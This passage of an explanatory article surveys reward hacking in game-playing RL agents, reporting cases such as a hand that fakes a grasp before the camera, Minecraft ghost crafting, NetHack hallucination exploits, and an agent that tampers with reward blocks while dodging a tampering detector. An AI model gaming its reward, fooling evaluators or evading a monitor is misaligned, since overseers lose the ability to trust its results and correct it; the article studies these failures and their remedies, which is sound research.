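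The theorem assumes that the policy has access to the full state, but an agent that plays from pixels doesn't, and it may see exactly the same frames as the evaluator. The result still applies if both "best" policies are chosen from among those that act on frames, because the proof compares only the two policies' average returns. However, the theorem describes the best policy after unlimited feedback, and real training may stop well short of it. The theorem also predicts neither failure when the policy that looks best is truly best.

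Lang and colleagues also ask what would happen if the training program knew the evaluator's beliefs and took them into account. In their small experiments, this led to the best policy in three of four settings in which standard training had missed it. Even perfect knowledge of the beliefs can leave the goal undetermined, however. Suppose the evaluator gives an overlap a value of 0.9 and believes that it is a real grasp with probability 0.9. If g is the value of a grasp and b the value of blocking the view, then

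0.9g + 0.1b = 0.9.

The intended values, g = 1 and b = 0, satisfy this equation. So do g = 0 and b = 9, which would make blocking the view the goal. The program can't choose between them from this feedback alone.

Lang and Forré propose crediting feedback to what the evaluator believed had happened. If a person praises a hand in front of a ball because they think it is holding the ball, the program should learn that holding the ball is good. Lang and Forré use beliefs about features, such as the degree to which a grasp is present, instead of beliefs about entire courses of events, because people are unlikely to track every detail of a simulation. They prove that feedback determines the goal if the evaluator's beliefs about the available observations vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. For the hand, one more clip that the evaluator is certain shows a grasp would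 be enough, because it would establish that g = 1, and the equation would then give b = 0.

The difficulty is finding out what people believe. Lang and Forré suggest adapting large pretrained models to represent those beliefs approximately. Their paper is theoretical, and they call the suggestion preliminary.

### Human judgment in a 3D playhouse

Despite these problems, training on human judgments of video can work, and it did in the largest study in a 3D environment. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues trained DeepMind agents in the Playhouse, a simulated house with multiple rooms. The Playhouse is based on earlier environments built with the Unity game engine (*Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*, 2021). A person gives an instruction or asks a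 question, and the agent carries it out or answers. The instructions are open-ended, such as putting a tissue roll in the bathtub, so nobody could write a reward program for all of them.

The agent first learned by imitating people. Raters then watched recorded episodes from the agent's viewpoint and marked moments of progress or regression. They made 5,104,000 marks over 364,690 episodes, an average of 14 per five-minute episode. Most episodes had only one rater.

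Abramson and colleagues trained the reward model on pairs of moments from the same episode. They didn't ask people to compare different episodes, because two open-ended interactions can have too little in common. If a rater marked progress between two moments, the model learned to give the later one a higher value, and if the rater marked regression, a lower one. The model received the history of images and dialogue up to each moment. For about a third of the episodes, the researchers also created an artificial failure by swapping in the wrong instruction or the wrong reply.

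The reward at each step was the change in the model's value,

rₜ = U(xₜ₊₁) − U(xₜ),

where xₜ is the history up to step t and U(xₜ) the value that the model gives it. Added up without discounting, these rewards equal the final value minus the initial one. An agent that repeatedly picks up and drops the same object therefore gains nothing unless the model assigns a higher value at the end. This removes the simplest kind of loop, such as the one in CoastRunners, provided that the model isn't itself fooled by repetition.

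In live tests, people judged that the trained agent succeeded 89% of the time, about 93% of the human success rate (the paper also gives 92%). Human judgments alone can't rule out that the agent had merely learned to look successful. But the people in the live tests had their own avatars in the house, so their viewpoint differed from that of the raters who had watched through the agent's camera.

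The stronger evidence comes from six test tasks in which programs checked success but never supplied the agent's rewards. On one task, placing one object next to another, the agent trained with reinforcement learning succeeded about twice as often as the agent trained only to imitate people. Reinforcement learning also improved results on the other five tasks. The reward model's scores and the independently checked results rose together, which doesn't happen when an agent only learns to exploit the reward model's errors.

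Agents trained directly on the rewards from those six programs did well on the test tasks but poorly on people's varied requests. Human judgment of a wide range of behavior, though fallible, was therefore a better guide to the designers' goal than an exact check of a narrow task.

Several features of the study may have helped keep the agent from deceiving its raters. The agent was already fairly competent before reinforcement learning began, so succeeding may have been easier than faking success convincingly. It kept training on human demonstrations throughout, which discouraged unusual behavior. Raters also saw whole episodes rather than isolated images. Abramson and colleagues did not test how much each feature contributed.

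They also warn that a reward model is useful only near the current policy, so people must provide more feedback as training continues. This is the practical effect of an average that depends on the policy. For a tower-building task, they collected 55,000 episodes, trained a new agent, then collected another 66,000 episodes from that agent and updated the reward model. After the second round, the agent scored better than people. Raters may also judge short-term progress better than long-term consequences, so an agent may avoid a necessary step because it looks like a setback.

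### Looking for mistakes before the agent finds them

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) searched for errors in the reward model before they deployed the agent. Their agent saw first-person images of 96 by 72 pixels and had to collect three apples in a 3D arena, one of them behind a gate. It also had to avoid hazards, such as falling off the edge in one version. People watched clips generated by a learned simulator and drew a curve showing how much reward the agent deserved at each moment.

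The first reward model learned from curves for 500 clips of random behavior. Rahtz and colleagues then searched for sequences of actions to which this model gave very high or very low rewards, and asked people to judge 100 clips of each kind. If a clip scored highly for the wrong reason, a person could correct the score. In the arena with the open edge, the final agent ate two of the three apples on average, compared with one for an agent that moved at random. A standard reinforcement learning agent with access to the true reward ate all three but fell off the edge more than 900 times while learning.

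Rahtz and colleagues also had to infer from a change in the image that the agent had eaten an apple. The curves rewarded closeness to a visible apple, so an agent that followed them would walk up to an apple and stop. To make it eat the apple, the researchers added a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward reached at least 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps. Usually the reward fell because the agent had eaten a nearby apple and it had disappeared, but in principle turning sharply away from the apple could cause a similar drop. The average of two apples eaten suggests that the bonus worked well enough in this arena, but a different layout or a faster turn could change how often such a drop meant that the agent had eaten an apple.

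The search for extreme scores finds mistakes that random clips would probably miss, but people can correct only the mistakes they recognize. Rahtz and colleagues assume that a person can tell when the agent is in or near an unsafe state, and they caution that this may not hold for future systems whose tampering is harder to detect. The search could have found the fake grasp early, when the hand was only in front of the object, but an evaluator with the same single view might still have approved it.

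## Rewards taken from the score, the inventory or on-screen text

Many designers use a program instead of a human judge to assign the reward. The program applies the same rule at every step and takes little compute, but it relies on information such as the score, the inventory or on-screen text. In Minecraft, OpenAI's VPT agent found a way to put a false entry in its inventory.

### Ghost crafting in Minecraft

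A Minecraft player can make an item by opening the inventory and clicking on a recipe. The game then moves the ingredients into a crafting grid, and the player takes out the finished item. Dharna and colleagues report that VPT exploited a glitch in this process.

1. The agent opens the inventory and clicks on the recipe for a crafting table, the workbench that players need for making most tools.
2. It closes the inventory before the game has filled the crafting grid.
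3. A crafting table appears in the inventory anyway. The agent has spent no wood, and the game registers no crafting event.
4. The reward program detects the new item and pays the agent as if it had made a real table.
5. The agent can't use the table. Without a working one it can't make a wooden pickaxe, so it can't mine stone or make better tools.

A ghost table presumably looks the same as a real one in the inventory, so the difference would show only when the agent tried to place the table on the ground.

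Stopping at a ghost table is a poor strategy even under the flawed reward. In Baker and colleagues' reward list, the logs, planks, sticks and crafting table are worth 4 points in total, while everything up to and including an iron pickaxe is worth 24. In CoastRunners, by contrast, circling earned more than finishing the race. The VPT agent could still learn to use the glitch because an agent that has never used a working table has never received the later rewards. In its experience, a real table and a ghost table both bring 1 point, and the ghost table takes less work.

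Baker and colleagues started reinforcement learning from two versions of VPT. The general model had imitated the whole collection of web videos. The early-game model had extra imitation training on about 3,000 hours of video from the first five minutes of recordings in which players seemed to be starting a new world. According to Dharna and colleagues, only the agent that started from the general model developed ghost crafting. VPT's developers suspect that the early-game model was more likely to make tables and simple tools properly because nearly all of its extra training showed people doing so.

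The crafting rates before reinforcement learning fit this explanation, since an agent that rarely makes a real table has few chances to discover what a table leads to. The general model made 0.19 crafting tables per hour, while the paid human players made 5.44. The early-game model made 2.5 times as many as the general model. These figures come from a larger network than the one that went through reinforcement learning.

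The starting habits also lasted. Baker and colleagues penalized the agent for drifting away from the policy it had learned by imitation, and they reduced the penalty's weight only slightly after each round of training. After 4,000 rounds, the penalty still had about 14% of its original weight. Once an agent reaches the later rewards often enough, ghost crafting reduces its total reward, and Dharna and colleagues suggest that the agent then stops doing it.

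It is unclear how much progress the glitch prevented. The agent that started from the general model ended with about 13 points per episode, and the one that started from the early-game model with 25. The reinforcement learning sections of the original 2022 paper don't mention ghost items. They describe an agent that learned everything up to mining iron ore and making furnaces but failed to smelt iron, probably because the general model was so unlikely to do so. In the first published account of the glitch, Dharna and colleagues (2026) write that the agent failed to learn even what it needed for a pickaxe. The two accounts can't describe the same behavior, since mining iron ore requires a stone pickaxe, and making one requires a working crafting table.

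Jeff Clune is an author of both papers, which makes the later account more credible, but that account may refer to a different training run. The agent might also have ghost-crafted its furnace, which would have earned the furnace reward but left the agent unable to smelt anything, as the 2022 paper reports. Neither paper mentions a ghost-crafted furnace. The 12-point gap is therefore not a reliable measure of the damage.

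Reward curves alone would not have revealed the cause. When Baker and colleagues removed the penalty for drifting, the agent that started from the early-game model obtained only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. They attribute this to the agent forgetting later skills, which it had not yet had occasion to use, while it practiced the first ones. An agent stuck with ghost tables would stall at the same four items. Telling the two problems apart requires watching the agent play or comparing its new items with the game's record of crafting events. Tying the reward to those events would be a simple fix for ghost tables, because they would then earn no reward.

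If the glitch also works for diamond pickaxes, whose rewards had no cap, an agent with a real crafting table might have earned more by collecting 8 points repeatedly. Neither paper reports an agent that did so.

### Bonuses that an agent can't farm

VPT's item rewards are shaping rewards, like the targets in CoastRunners, and they can encourage the wrong behavior even without a glitch. After making a wooden pickaxe, an agent earns the cobblestone reward fastest by digging straight down and leaving the crafting table behind. But it needs a table to make the next item, a stone pickaxe, so it does better to pick up the table first, even though this delays the cobblestone by a few seconds. Baker and colleagues therefore call the reward deceptive. Their best agent still learned to make stone pickaxes reliably.

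Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, worked out which shaping rewards leave the best policy unchanged. The designer first chooses a potential Φ(s), a number that expresses how promising each state s looks. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the ordinary reward plus a bonus of

F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. The agent earns a bonus for moving to a more promising state and pays it back when it returns.

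Suppose an agent can walk in a loop from A to B to C and back to A. A, B and C have potentials of 0, 1 and 2, and γ is 0.9. The table compares the potential-based bonus with a one-sided bonus that gives 1 point for each step forward and subtracts nothing for going back.

| Step | One-sided bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 |
| B to C | 1 | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 |
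| C to A | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 |
| One lap, discounted | 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 | 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.81 × 2 = 0 |

The one-sided bonus rewards the agent for every lap, so it may never leave the loop, whereas the potential-based bonus adds no net reward however many times the agent goes around.

The same cancellation happens on any route. After T steps, all the intermediate potentials have dropped out of the discounted sum, which leaves

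γᵀ·Φ(final state) − Φ(first state).

The first term shrinks to zero if play continues forever, and if the episode ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. Either way, the total bonus is −Φ(first state) for every policy, so it can't change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that for any bonus on moves between states that lacks this form, there is some environment and some ordinary reward for which the bonus changes the best policy.

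Agents also farmed a bonus in StarCraft II, a strategy game seen from above, where they received data about the units instead of images. Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers rewarded the agents for damaging enemy health or shields. The shields of one faction, the Protoss, grow back over time, and the agents learned to leave these enemies alive, let the shields recover and damage them again. If the potential had been the enemies' current total damage, the agents would have lost points as the shields recovered, and the cycle would have earned nothing.

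VPT's item rewards are one-sided too: the agent earns points for gaining an item but loses none for using it up. For most items, only the caps prevented endless farming. If Baker and colleagues had used a potential-based reward instead, with γ at 0.999, the agent would have earned 0.999 points for gaining an item with a potential of 1 and lost 0.001 points for every step it kept the item. A ghost table would then have earned nothing in the long run.

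The agent's only lasting reward would have been the ordinary one for the final goal, a diamond pickaxe, which even the best version of VPT rarely made. The theorem on potential-based reward shaping guarantees that the bonus doesn't change which policy is best, but not that training will find that policy.

### When the potential comes from frames

A designer who can't read the game's state might compute the potential from the screen, for example by estimating how much a frame looks like a finished house. Each visit to a state then produces the same frame and the same potential, so the bonuses still cancel. An agent that turns toward a house and then away again gains nothing overall. This holds even if the program misclassifies a wall as a house, because the agent loses the bonus for seeing the wall when it looks elsewhere.

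The protection fails if the episode ends while the wall fills the screen and the program doesn't set the final potential to zero. The agent then keeps the bonus, so it gets more reward by finishing on a misleading frame. Setting the final potential to zero removes the bonus, but it also removes the bonus of an agent that has built a real house. A potential can therefore guide the agent, but a separate check has to establish whether it reached the goal. The reward in the Playhouse study worked in a similar way but let the agent keep the final value, so an agent could have exploited it by ending on a misleading frame.

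Designers can also break the cancellation by accident. If they drop the negative half of the bonus to reward progress without punishing setbacks, the agent can earn points by looking at a house, looking away and looking back. If the potential comes from a neural network that they update during an episode, the agent may gain one amount for a frame and later lose a different amount.

Even when the cancellation holds, ambiguous frames make the bonus a worse guide. Two positions that look alike get the same potential, even if one is around the corner from the goal and the other is far away. The agent may then spend much of its training in places that only look promising. The best policy does not change, but the agent may take longer to find it or never find it.

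### How SIMA 2 reads success from the screen

In eight commercial games, the SIMA Team used programs to judge whether SIMA 2 succeeded. These programs check on-screen text, pixel colors, or the agent's keyboard and mouse actions. Someone has to write each program by hand, but it can then score any number of attempts.

A check of the score, the inventory or on-screen text detects a sign of success, which can appear even when the agent hasn't done the task. For example, a program might check whether an agent has opened a chest by looking for the word "chest" on the screen. In some games an object's name appears whenever the player points at it, so an agent that looks around the room might pass the check by luck.

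The SIMA Team has made its tests stricter. Where it makes sense, the text must now stay on the screen for several seconds, whereas older tests counted success as soon as it appeared. The team reasons that an agent that acts intentionally will pause when it considers the task done. In some tasks, the agent also fails if it performs too many actions after completing the task. This tests whether the agent recognizes that it has finished, which matters when a user wants to give it several instructions in a row. The team also added many more task sequences, in which the agent succeeds only if it completes every step.

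These rules are safeguards, and the SIMA Team does not report that any agent learned to exploit the text or color checks. The previous agent, SIMA 1, succeeds less often on the new tests than on the old ones, but the team also added many tasks, so the drop doesn't show how often the old tests had counted a brief flash of text as success.

The stricter rules still allow some false positives. An agent that opens a menu containing the right word and then stops would satisfy both the persistence rule and the limit on later actions. Standing still is also an imperfect sign that the agent knows it has finished. The SIMA Team included training examples in which the agent does nothing after completing a task, so the agent may stop because it has learned to stop in situations that look similar.

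The risk grows when designers use such a check as a training reward. A weak check in an evaluation mainly lets through accidental successes, but an agent in training tries many behaviors and repeats whatever the check accepts. SIMA 2's training games included several commercial titles, so some of the verification functions in its reinforcement learning probably read the screen as well. The team also ran the functions on recordings of human play to find moments when a player had reached a goal, and built new training tasks around those moments, so a false positive could have produced a faulty task.

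Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that exploited a check on displayed symbols in NetHack, a 2D dungeon game drawn in text. The task was to reach the Oracle, a character several levels down, and the agent appeared to succeed in 40% of its attempts, far more than earlier agents. But it had stayed on the first level, where it killed and ate a monster called a yellow mold. This made its character hallucinate, so every monster on the screen kept changing its appearance at random. Eventually, a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the program recorded a success.

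Requiring the symbol to persist might have stopped this exploit, because the hallucinated shapes change at every step. Earlier agents trained on the same task without finding the loophole. The researchers suspect this agent found it because a language model had helped shape its rewards, which made it better at exploring the game's rarer features. A check that worked against weaker agents may therefore fail against a more capable one.

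### When the agent can move the measuring device

The NetHack program applied its rule correctly to a misleading display. An agent might also interfere with the reward after the program has computed it. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) calls this tampering and presents a 3D world, built at DeepMind, for studying it. The agent sees the world in first person and collects apples. It receives its reward through two blocks in the same world, and the distance between them along one axis encodes the reward's value.

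Suppose the base block stands at position 0. To send a reward of 1, the program places the second block at position 1, and the agent receives the difference between the two positions. If the agent pushes the second block to position 6, it receives 6 once, and then the program puts the block back. If it pushes the base block to −5, later rewards are also wrong, because the program still places the second block relative to the base's original position. The agent then receives 6 when the program sends 1, and 5 when it sends 0.

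Kumar and colleagues assume that the reward function itself is correct, which separates tampering from gaming. Tampering means that the program computes the right reward but the agent receives a different number. In gaming, the program computes a high reward for the wrong behavior. CoastRunners is a case of gaming because the score reached the agent unchanged. Designers have to change the reward function to fix gaming, whereas fixing tampering means protecting the channel that carries the reward or removing the agent's incentive to interfere.

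Ghost crafting is harder to classify because the answer depends on what the rule was. The agent gamed the rule if it was to reward any item that appears in the inventory, but tampered with it if the rule was to reward items the agent had really made and the inventory only passed this information on. Kumar and colleagues' example of a digital assistant allows for the second, broader reading, because they count biased information reaching the user as corrupted feedback. In practice, designers need to identify which step produced the false number, in this case the Minecraft inventory.

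### Decoupled approval

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) tested a remedy in this world. Their main task is set in a large room with small apples worth 1 point each. Standing on a sensor opens a door to a large apple worth 10 points. Eating the large apple ends the episode, so the agent should collect the small ones first.

The remedy combines two changes. First, a judge rates each action, taking its later consequences into account, and the agent learns only from this immediate rating, so it gains nothing from preparing to tamper later. Second, at each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and learns from the judge's rating of the other.

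Suppose that picking up an apple deserves a rating of 1 and pushing a block deserves 0, but pushing adds 10 to whatever rating the blocks transmit. The agent currently chooses each action half the time. If it learns from ratings of the action it carries out, it receives 1 for the apple and 10 for pushing, so it learns to push. With decoupling, the agent pushes a block half the time whichever action the judge rates. This adds 5 to both average ratings, making them 6 for the apple and 5 for pushing, so the apple keeps its correct 1-point lead.

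Uesato and colleagues proved that this works if tampering adds the same amount to every action's rating. They tested it with two standard learning methods: Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, and policy gradients, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. They counted an episode as tampering if the transmitted number was ever off by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
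|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward sent through the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reward sent directly, for comparison | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% probably reflects accidental bumps. Decoupled approval with policy gradients brought tampering down to that level. Much of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from training only on an immediate, farsighted rating, even without decoupling. Agents trained this way without decoupling tampered when they came across a block on their way to an apple, then went on with the task. Uesato and colleagues warn that this part of the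 improvement depends on the task, and that ignoring later rewards might help much less where a single action can do more damage.

The figures are averages over two training runs per method. Most agents varied little between runs, but the ordinary agent's tampering rate varied by about 20 percentage points. The difference between 78% and 84% therefore doesn't show that the detector made tampering worse.

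The detector did not prevent tampering, although it had worked well beforehand. It was a neural network trained on labeled examples of tampering and normal play, and it caught every episode in which an ordinary agent it had not seen before tampered. Uesato and colleagues then penalized a new agent according to the detector's estimated probability that it was tampering, and ended the episode when this estimate exceeded 50%. The agent learned to spin between the two blocks and move each one a little at a time. In 46% of episodes, it tampered without triggering the cutoff. As with the hand in front of the camera, a check that was accurate on earlier behavior became unreliable once training rewarded the agent for getting past it.

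Decoupled approval's main advantage over a detector is that it doesn't need to recognize tampering. The judge in these experiments did not try to punish tampering. But the proof depends on the assumption that tampering shifts all ratings equally, as moving a block in this world roughly does. An agent that covered a line of text could erase the information, and one that persuaded a human judge to approve of tampering would raise the rating of that action in particular. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of tampering violate their assumption.

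The method also needs a judge that can predict the consequences of an action. In the experiments, the judge was a neural network that had already learned the task from true rewards delivered to it directly. For a task without such a reward, people would have to supply the ratings.

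## Rewards from vision-language models

When a program can't read a reward from the screen, a vision-language model can compare the frames with a written description of the task. A single model might then supply the reward for any task a designer can describe. Much of the research on this idea in 3D games builds on MineDojo, a collection of thousands of Minecraft tasks that Fan and colleagues published in 2022 with a model called MineCLIP.

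### Turning a match into a reward

MineCLIP is a Minecraft version of CLIP, a model that learned from images paired with captions. MineCLIP has one network for video and another for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. It was trained on about 640,000 clips from narrated YouTube videos to move each clip's embedding closer to that of its own narration and further from those of other narrations. The similarity between a clip's embedding and a description's embedding then measures how well the description fits the clip.

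Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*, give the steps that turn this match into a reward.

1. The software takes the agent's latest 16 frames.
2. It compares them with a prompt for the task, such as "hunt a cow in plains with a diamond sword", and with prompts for other tasks.
3. It converts the matches into probabilities that add up to 1. If m is the match with the task prompt and m₁, …, m_N are the matches with all N prompts, including the task prompt, the task's probability is P = e^m / (e^m₁ + … + e^m_N).
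4. It subtracts the probability that pure guessing would give, and replaces any negative result with zero:

r = max(P − 1/N, 0).

The table works through a made-up case with four prompts.

| What the frames show | Match with "hunt a cow" | Other three matches | P | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cow | 3 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| An empty plain | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| A pig | 0 | 2, 1, 1 | 0.07 | 0 |

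The agent receives this reward at every step while the cow is in view, and loses nothing when it looks away. Unlike a potential-based bonus, the reward therefore keeps accumulating even if the agent makes no progress. When the game can confirm that the agent has finished the task, designers usually add a separate reward for finishing. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, finishing earned 100 points, and the image reward had a weight of 0.1.

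### The agent that looked at the sky

Jiang and colleagues trained agents on eight Minecraft tasks, four of which were to hunt a cow, a sheep, a pig or a chicken. Besides pixels, the agents received their position, their compass heading and the names of the blocks around them, but the image reward came only from frames. On the chicken task, an agent trained with the official MineCLIP tended to keep looking at the sky. None of the four training runs produced an agent that killed a chicken in the final tests.

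Jiang and colleagues infer from this behavior that the sky produced a high image reward, though they do not report the score. They attribute this to the Minecraft videos used for training. The narrators often talk about things that are not on the screen, so MineCLIP learned some false associations between words and images. When the researchers trained the same kind of model on a cleaned set of clips, average success on the chicken task rose from 0% to 15.3%. This supports their explanation, but the four runs differed so much that the standard error was 10.6 percentage points.

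Staring at the sky was a poor strategy even under this flawed reward. The image reward is always below 1, so with a weight of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, staring for a whole episode earns less than 10 points, while a kill earns 100. But an untrained agent almost never makes a kill. If the sky gives an image reward of 0.5 at each step, staring earns about 5 discounted points over a 500-step episode. If the agent instead chases chickens, gets no image reward and makes a kill at step 50 with probability p, it earns about 60p discounted points on average. Chasing therefore earns more only when p exceeds about 8%. As with ghost crafting, the agent may settle for a small, reliable reward before it has learned how to earn the large one.

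MineCLIP has a second weakness that cleaner videos do not remove, which is that it gives a similarly high score whenever the target is in view, whether near or far. *Visual Grounding for Object-Level Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Lu, 2024) gives the example of an agent walking toward a cow. At three points, each closer than the last, the MineCLIP reward was 0.86, 0.57 and 0.60. Agents trained on this reward tended to stare at the target from a distance. The frames contain information about distance, because the cow grows larger as the agent approaches, but MineCLIP's score does not reliably reflect it.

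### Rewarding the size of the target

Jiang and colleagues therefore built CLIP4MC, a version of the model whose score rises as the target fills more of the screen. They assumed that an agent gets closer to the target animal or object as it makes progress on the task. To measure the target's size, they modified MineCLIP to score each small patch of a frame separately, then drew a box around the largest connected group of patches that matched the target's name.

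At first they gave clips with small targets less weight in training. That failed, because the model still learned to separate matching from nonmatching clips completely. They then mislabeled some clips on purpose. If the target fills a fraction a of the frame, training swaps the correct clip for a random wrong one with probability

0.5 × max(1 − a/0.02, 0).

This probability is 37.5% for a cow that fills 0.5% of the frame, 25% at 1%, and zero at 2% or more. The model thus learns to be less confident about distant animals, but it isn't taught to be more confident about an animal that fills 20% of the frame than about one that fills 2%. The score therefore gives its clearest guidance early in the approach.

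Over 5,000 steps of the cow hunt, the correlation between the reward and a transformed measure of the cow's size was 0.62 for the official MineCLIP, 0.66 for the version trained on cleaner clips and 0.81 for CLIP4MC. The official score therefore rose somewhat with size, although part of its correlation may only reflect whether a cow was in view.

The table gives success rates after a million steps of training, averaged over four runs.

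| Task | Official MineCLIP | MineCLIP on cleaned clips | CLIP4MC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 84.1% | 84.4% | 84.5% |
| Shear a sheep | 73.2% | 71.6% | 74.6% |
| Fight a spider | 82.7% | 75.4% | 85.8% |
| Fight a zombie | 57.4% | 63.6% | 70.4% |
| Hunt a cow | 11.6% | 17.3% | 39.8% |
| Hunt a sheep | 28.5% | 33.0% | 45.9% |
| Hunt a pig | 1.5% | 14.1% | 30.6% |
| Hunt a chicken | 0.0% | 15.3% | 26.1% |

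The new score made the most difference in the hunting tasks. A hunted animal runs away after the first blow, so the agent has to approach it repeatedly, and a score that ignores distance doesn't help with that. Spiders and zombies come toward the player, and an agent needs to reach a cow only once to milk it. Some of the hunting averages are unreliable. The official MineCLIP's 11.6% average for hunting cows has a standard error of 11.1 points, which would result from one successful run and three failed ones.

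The experiments also suggest that a model's accuracy at matching videos with text poorly predicts how well it works as a reward. Jiang and colleagues trained one version of MineCLIP on clips selected partly for large, visible targets, and another without that selection. The first version was slightly worse at finding the right text for a clip, but halfway through training, agents using its reward succeeded in 15.6% of cow hunts, compared with 0.7% for the other. By the end of training, the success rates were 17.3% and 12.1%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

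### Keeping the target in the center

The target's size on screen is still a proxy, and an agent can increase it in unhelpful ways. If two cows stand apart, the agent can fill more of the screen with cow by keeping both in view than by walking up to one. Jiang and Lu designed COPL to prevent this. It marks the patches of the frame where MineCLIP detects the target, gives patches near the center more weight, and averages the result over the whole frame. A patch at the middle of the left or right edge counts about a third as much as one in the center. The weighting also suits Minecraft, because players can strike only what is under the crosshair.

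In a test with two target animals, agents trained with the center weighting succeeded in 67.0% of cow hunts and 82.3% of sheep hunts, compared with 14.5% and 59.8% for agents trained without it. In the ordinary hunting tasks, the new reward did far better than the alternatives.

| Task | COPL's reward | Official MineCLIP | Reward for the kill only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt a cow | 71.3% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
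| Hunt a sheep | 68.8% | 5.3% | 2.5% |
| Hunt a pig | 58.3% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Hunt a chicken | 29.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

The last column confirms how seldom an agent without guidance learns to kill anything.

COPL's reward creates a different shortcut, because the agent receives it at every step while the animal is in view in front of it and loses it when the animal dies. Suppose a kill gives 100 points and the discount factor is 0.99, as in the CLIP4MC experiments. A cow that fills the middle half of the view in both height and width gives a reward of about 0.21, which COPL's weight of 5 raises to about 1.04 per step. Over 500 steps, this comes to about 104 discounted points, slightly more than the kill. An agent could then score highest by following a cow without hitting it. Agents trained with COPL's reward killed the cow in 71% of episodes, so they did not adopt this strategy, but a larger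 weight on the image reward or a smaller reward for the kill would make it more attractive.

Rewarding the agent only for the change in the original reward from one step to the next would stop it from accumulating reward this way, for the same reason that a potential-based bonus does. Jiang and Lu tried this and found that the agents learned poorly. They suspect that small errors in locating the animal from frame to frame masked the signal.

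The reward also doesn't depend on the verb in the instruction. "Milk a cow" and "hunt a cow" both reward the agent for facing a cow, so only the separate reward for finishing distinguishes the two tasks. Jiang and Lu acknowledge that their method gives up some of MineCLIP's generality in this way, and that it has no obvious target when the task is to build a house.

### Early evidence that such rewards can work

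The MineCLIP studies combined an image reward with a separate reward for finishing the task. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023), Baumli, Baveja and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the image reward could be enough by itself. They used CLIP models without any extra training on game images. Their agents had to find an object, lift it, or place it next to another one in the Playhouse, the simulated 3D house also used in the study of human feedback. A second set of tasks involved opening apps on a simulated phone, a 2D environment.

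Baumli and colleagues computed a probability for the goal much as MineCLIP does, but they gave a reward of 1 only when that probability exceeded a threshold, and then ended the episode. This prevented an agent from collecting more reward by keeping the target in view, but the agent could still end an episode early on a frame that the model misclassified as success.

Baumli and colleagues tracked the true reward during training without showing it to the agent. The image reward and the true reward rose together. A gap remained because the image reward was not perfectly accurate, but the true reward did not fall while the image reward kept rising. They claim this only for the amount of training they could run. The tasks also suited the method, because an object in the agent's hand is usually easy to see.

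Larger CLIP models gave better rewards. As model size increased from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the models became better at recognizing real successes in recorded episodes without accepting failures, and agents trained on their rewards completed more tasks. Wording also affected the results in the phone tasks, where a description of the finished state, "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android", worked better than the command "Open [TASK]", perhaps because CLIP learned from captions, which describe what a picture contains.

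In 2023, Rocamonde and colleagues also used CLIP as a reward to train a simulated humanoid robot. According to Baumli and colleagues, the method compares the goal description with a neutral one and removes the parts of the goal's embedding that are irrelevant to the task. If the robot should kneel, for example, the neutral text might describe a robot. The reward then depends less on whether the picture contains a robot, which every frame does, and more on the robot's posture.

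### Why false positives do more harm than missed successes

A judge can accept a failure (a false positive) or miss a success (a false negative). *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) compared the two by training agents on rewards that contained only one kind of error. False positives reduced the agents' final scores more than false negatives did.

For example, if a judge misses half of all finished houses, building a house still earns half the usual reward on average, and nothing else earns more. The agent learns more slowly, but the reward still favors building houses. If the judge instead mistakes a wall for a house, the agent can earn the full reward by building only a wall, which is easier.

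*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* found that false positives were common during training and traced some of them to language. Vision-language models often handle negation badly, so a model might give a high score to a video of an agent standing in lava when the instruction was to stay out of it. Agents trained on such rewards without error correction did worse than agents trained with a novelty reward, which doesn't depend on understanding the task. A correction called BIMI greatly reduced the share of rewards that were false positives.

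### SIMA 2 learns from Gemini's scores

CLIP-style models only measure how well a picture fits a sentence. Newer vision-language models can follow a written rubric, and the SIMA Team used Gemini with one to score SIMA 2's practice in ASKA. The rubric covered whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. The team calibrated the rubric on a small set of recorded attempts, adjusting the wording until Gemini's scores matched people's judgments about which of two attempts was better.

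Agreeing with people about which of two attempts is better doesn't show that Gemini can tell success from failure. If two attempts both failed and people preferred the first, Gemini could agree with them by scoring the attempts 70 and 60, but both scores would exceed the threshold of 50 and count as successes. The recordings were also made before the new training, and a reward that is accurate for one policy may not be accurate for the next.

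In the first experiment, the agent practiced a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries, putting out a campfire and opening a workshop's menu. It scored above 50 on fewer than a quarter of them at the start and on all of them after several rounds of practice and training. By then, its average score was higher than that of people who had played ASKA for at least several hours.

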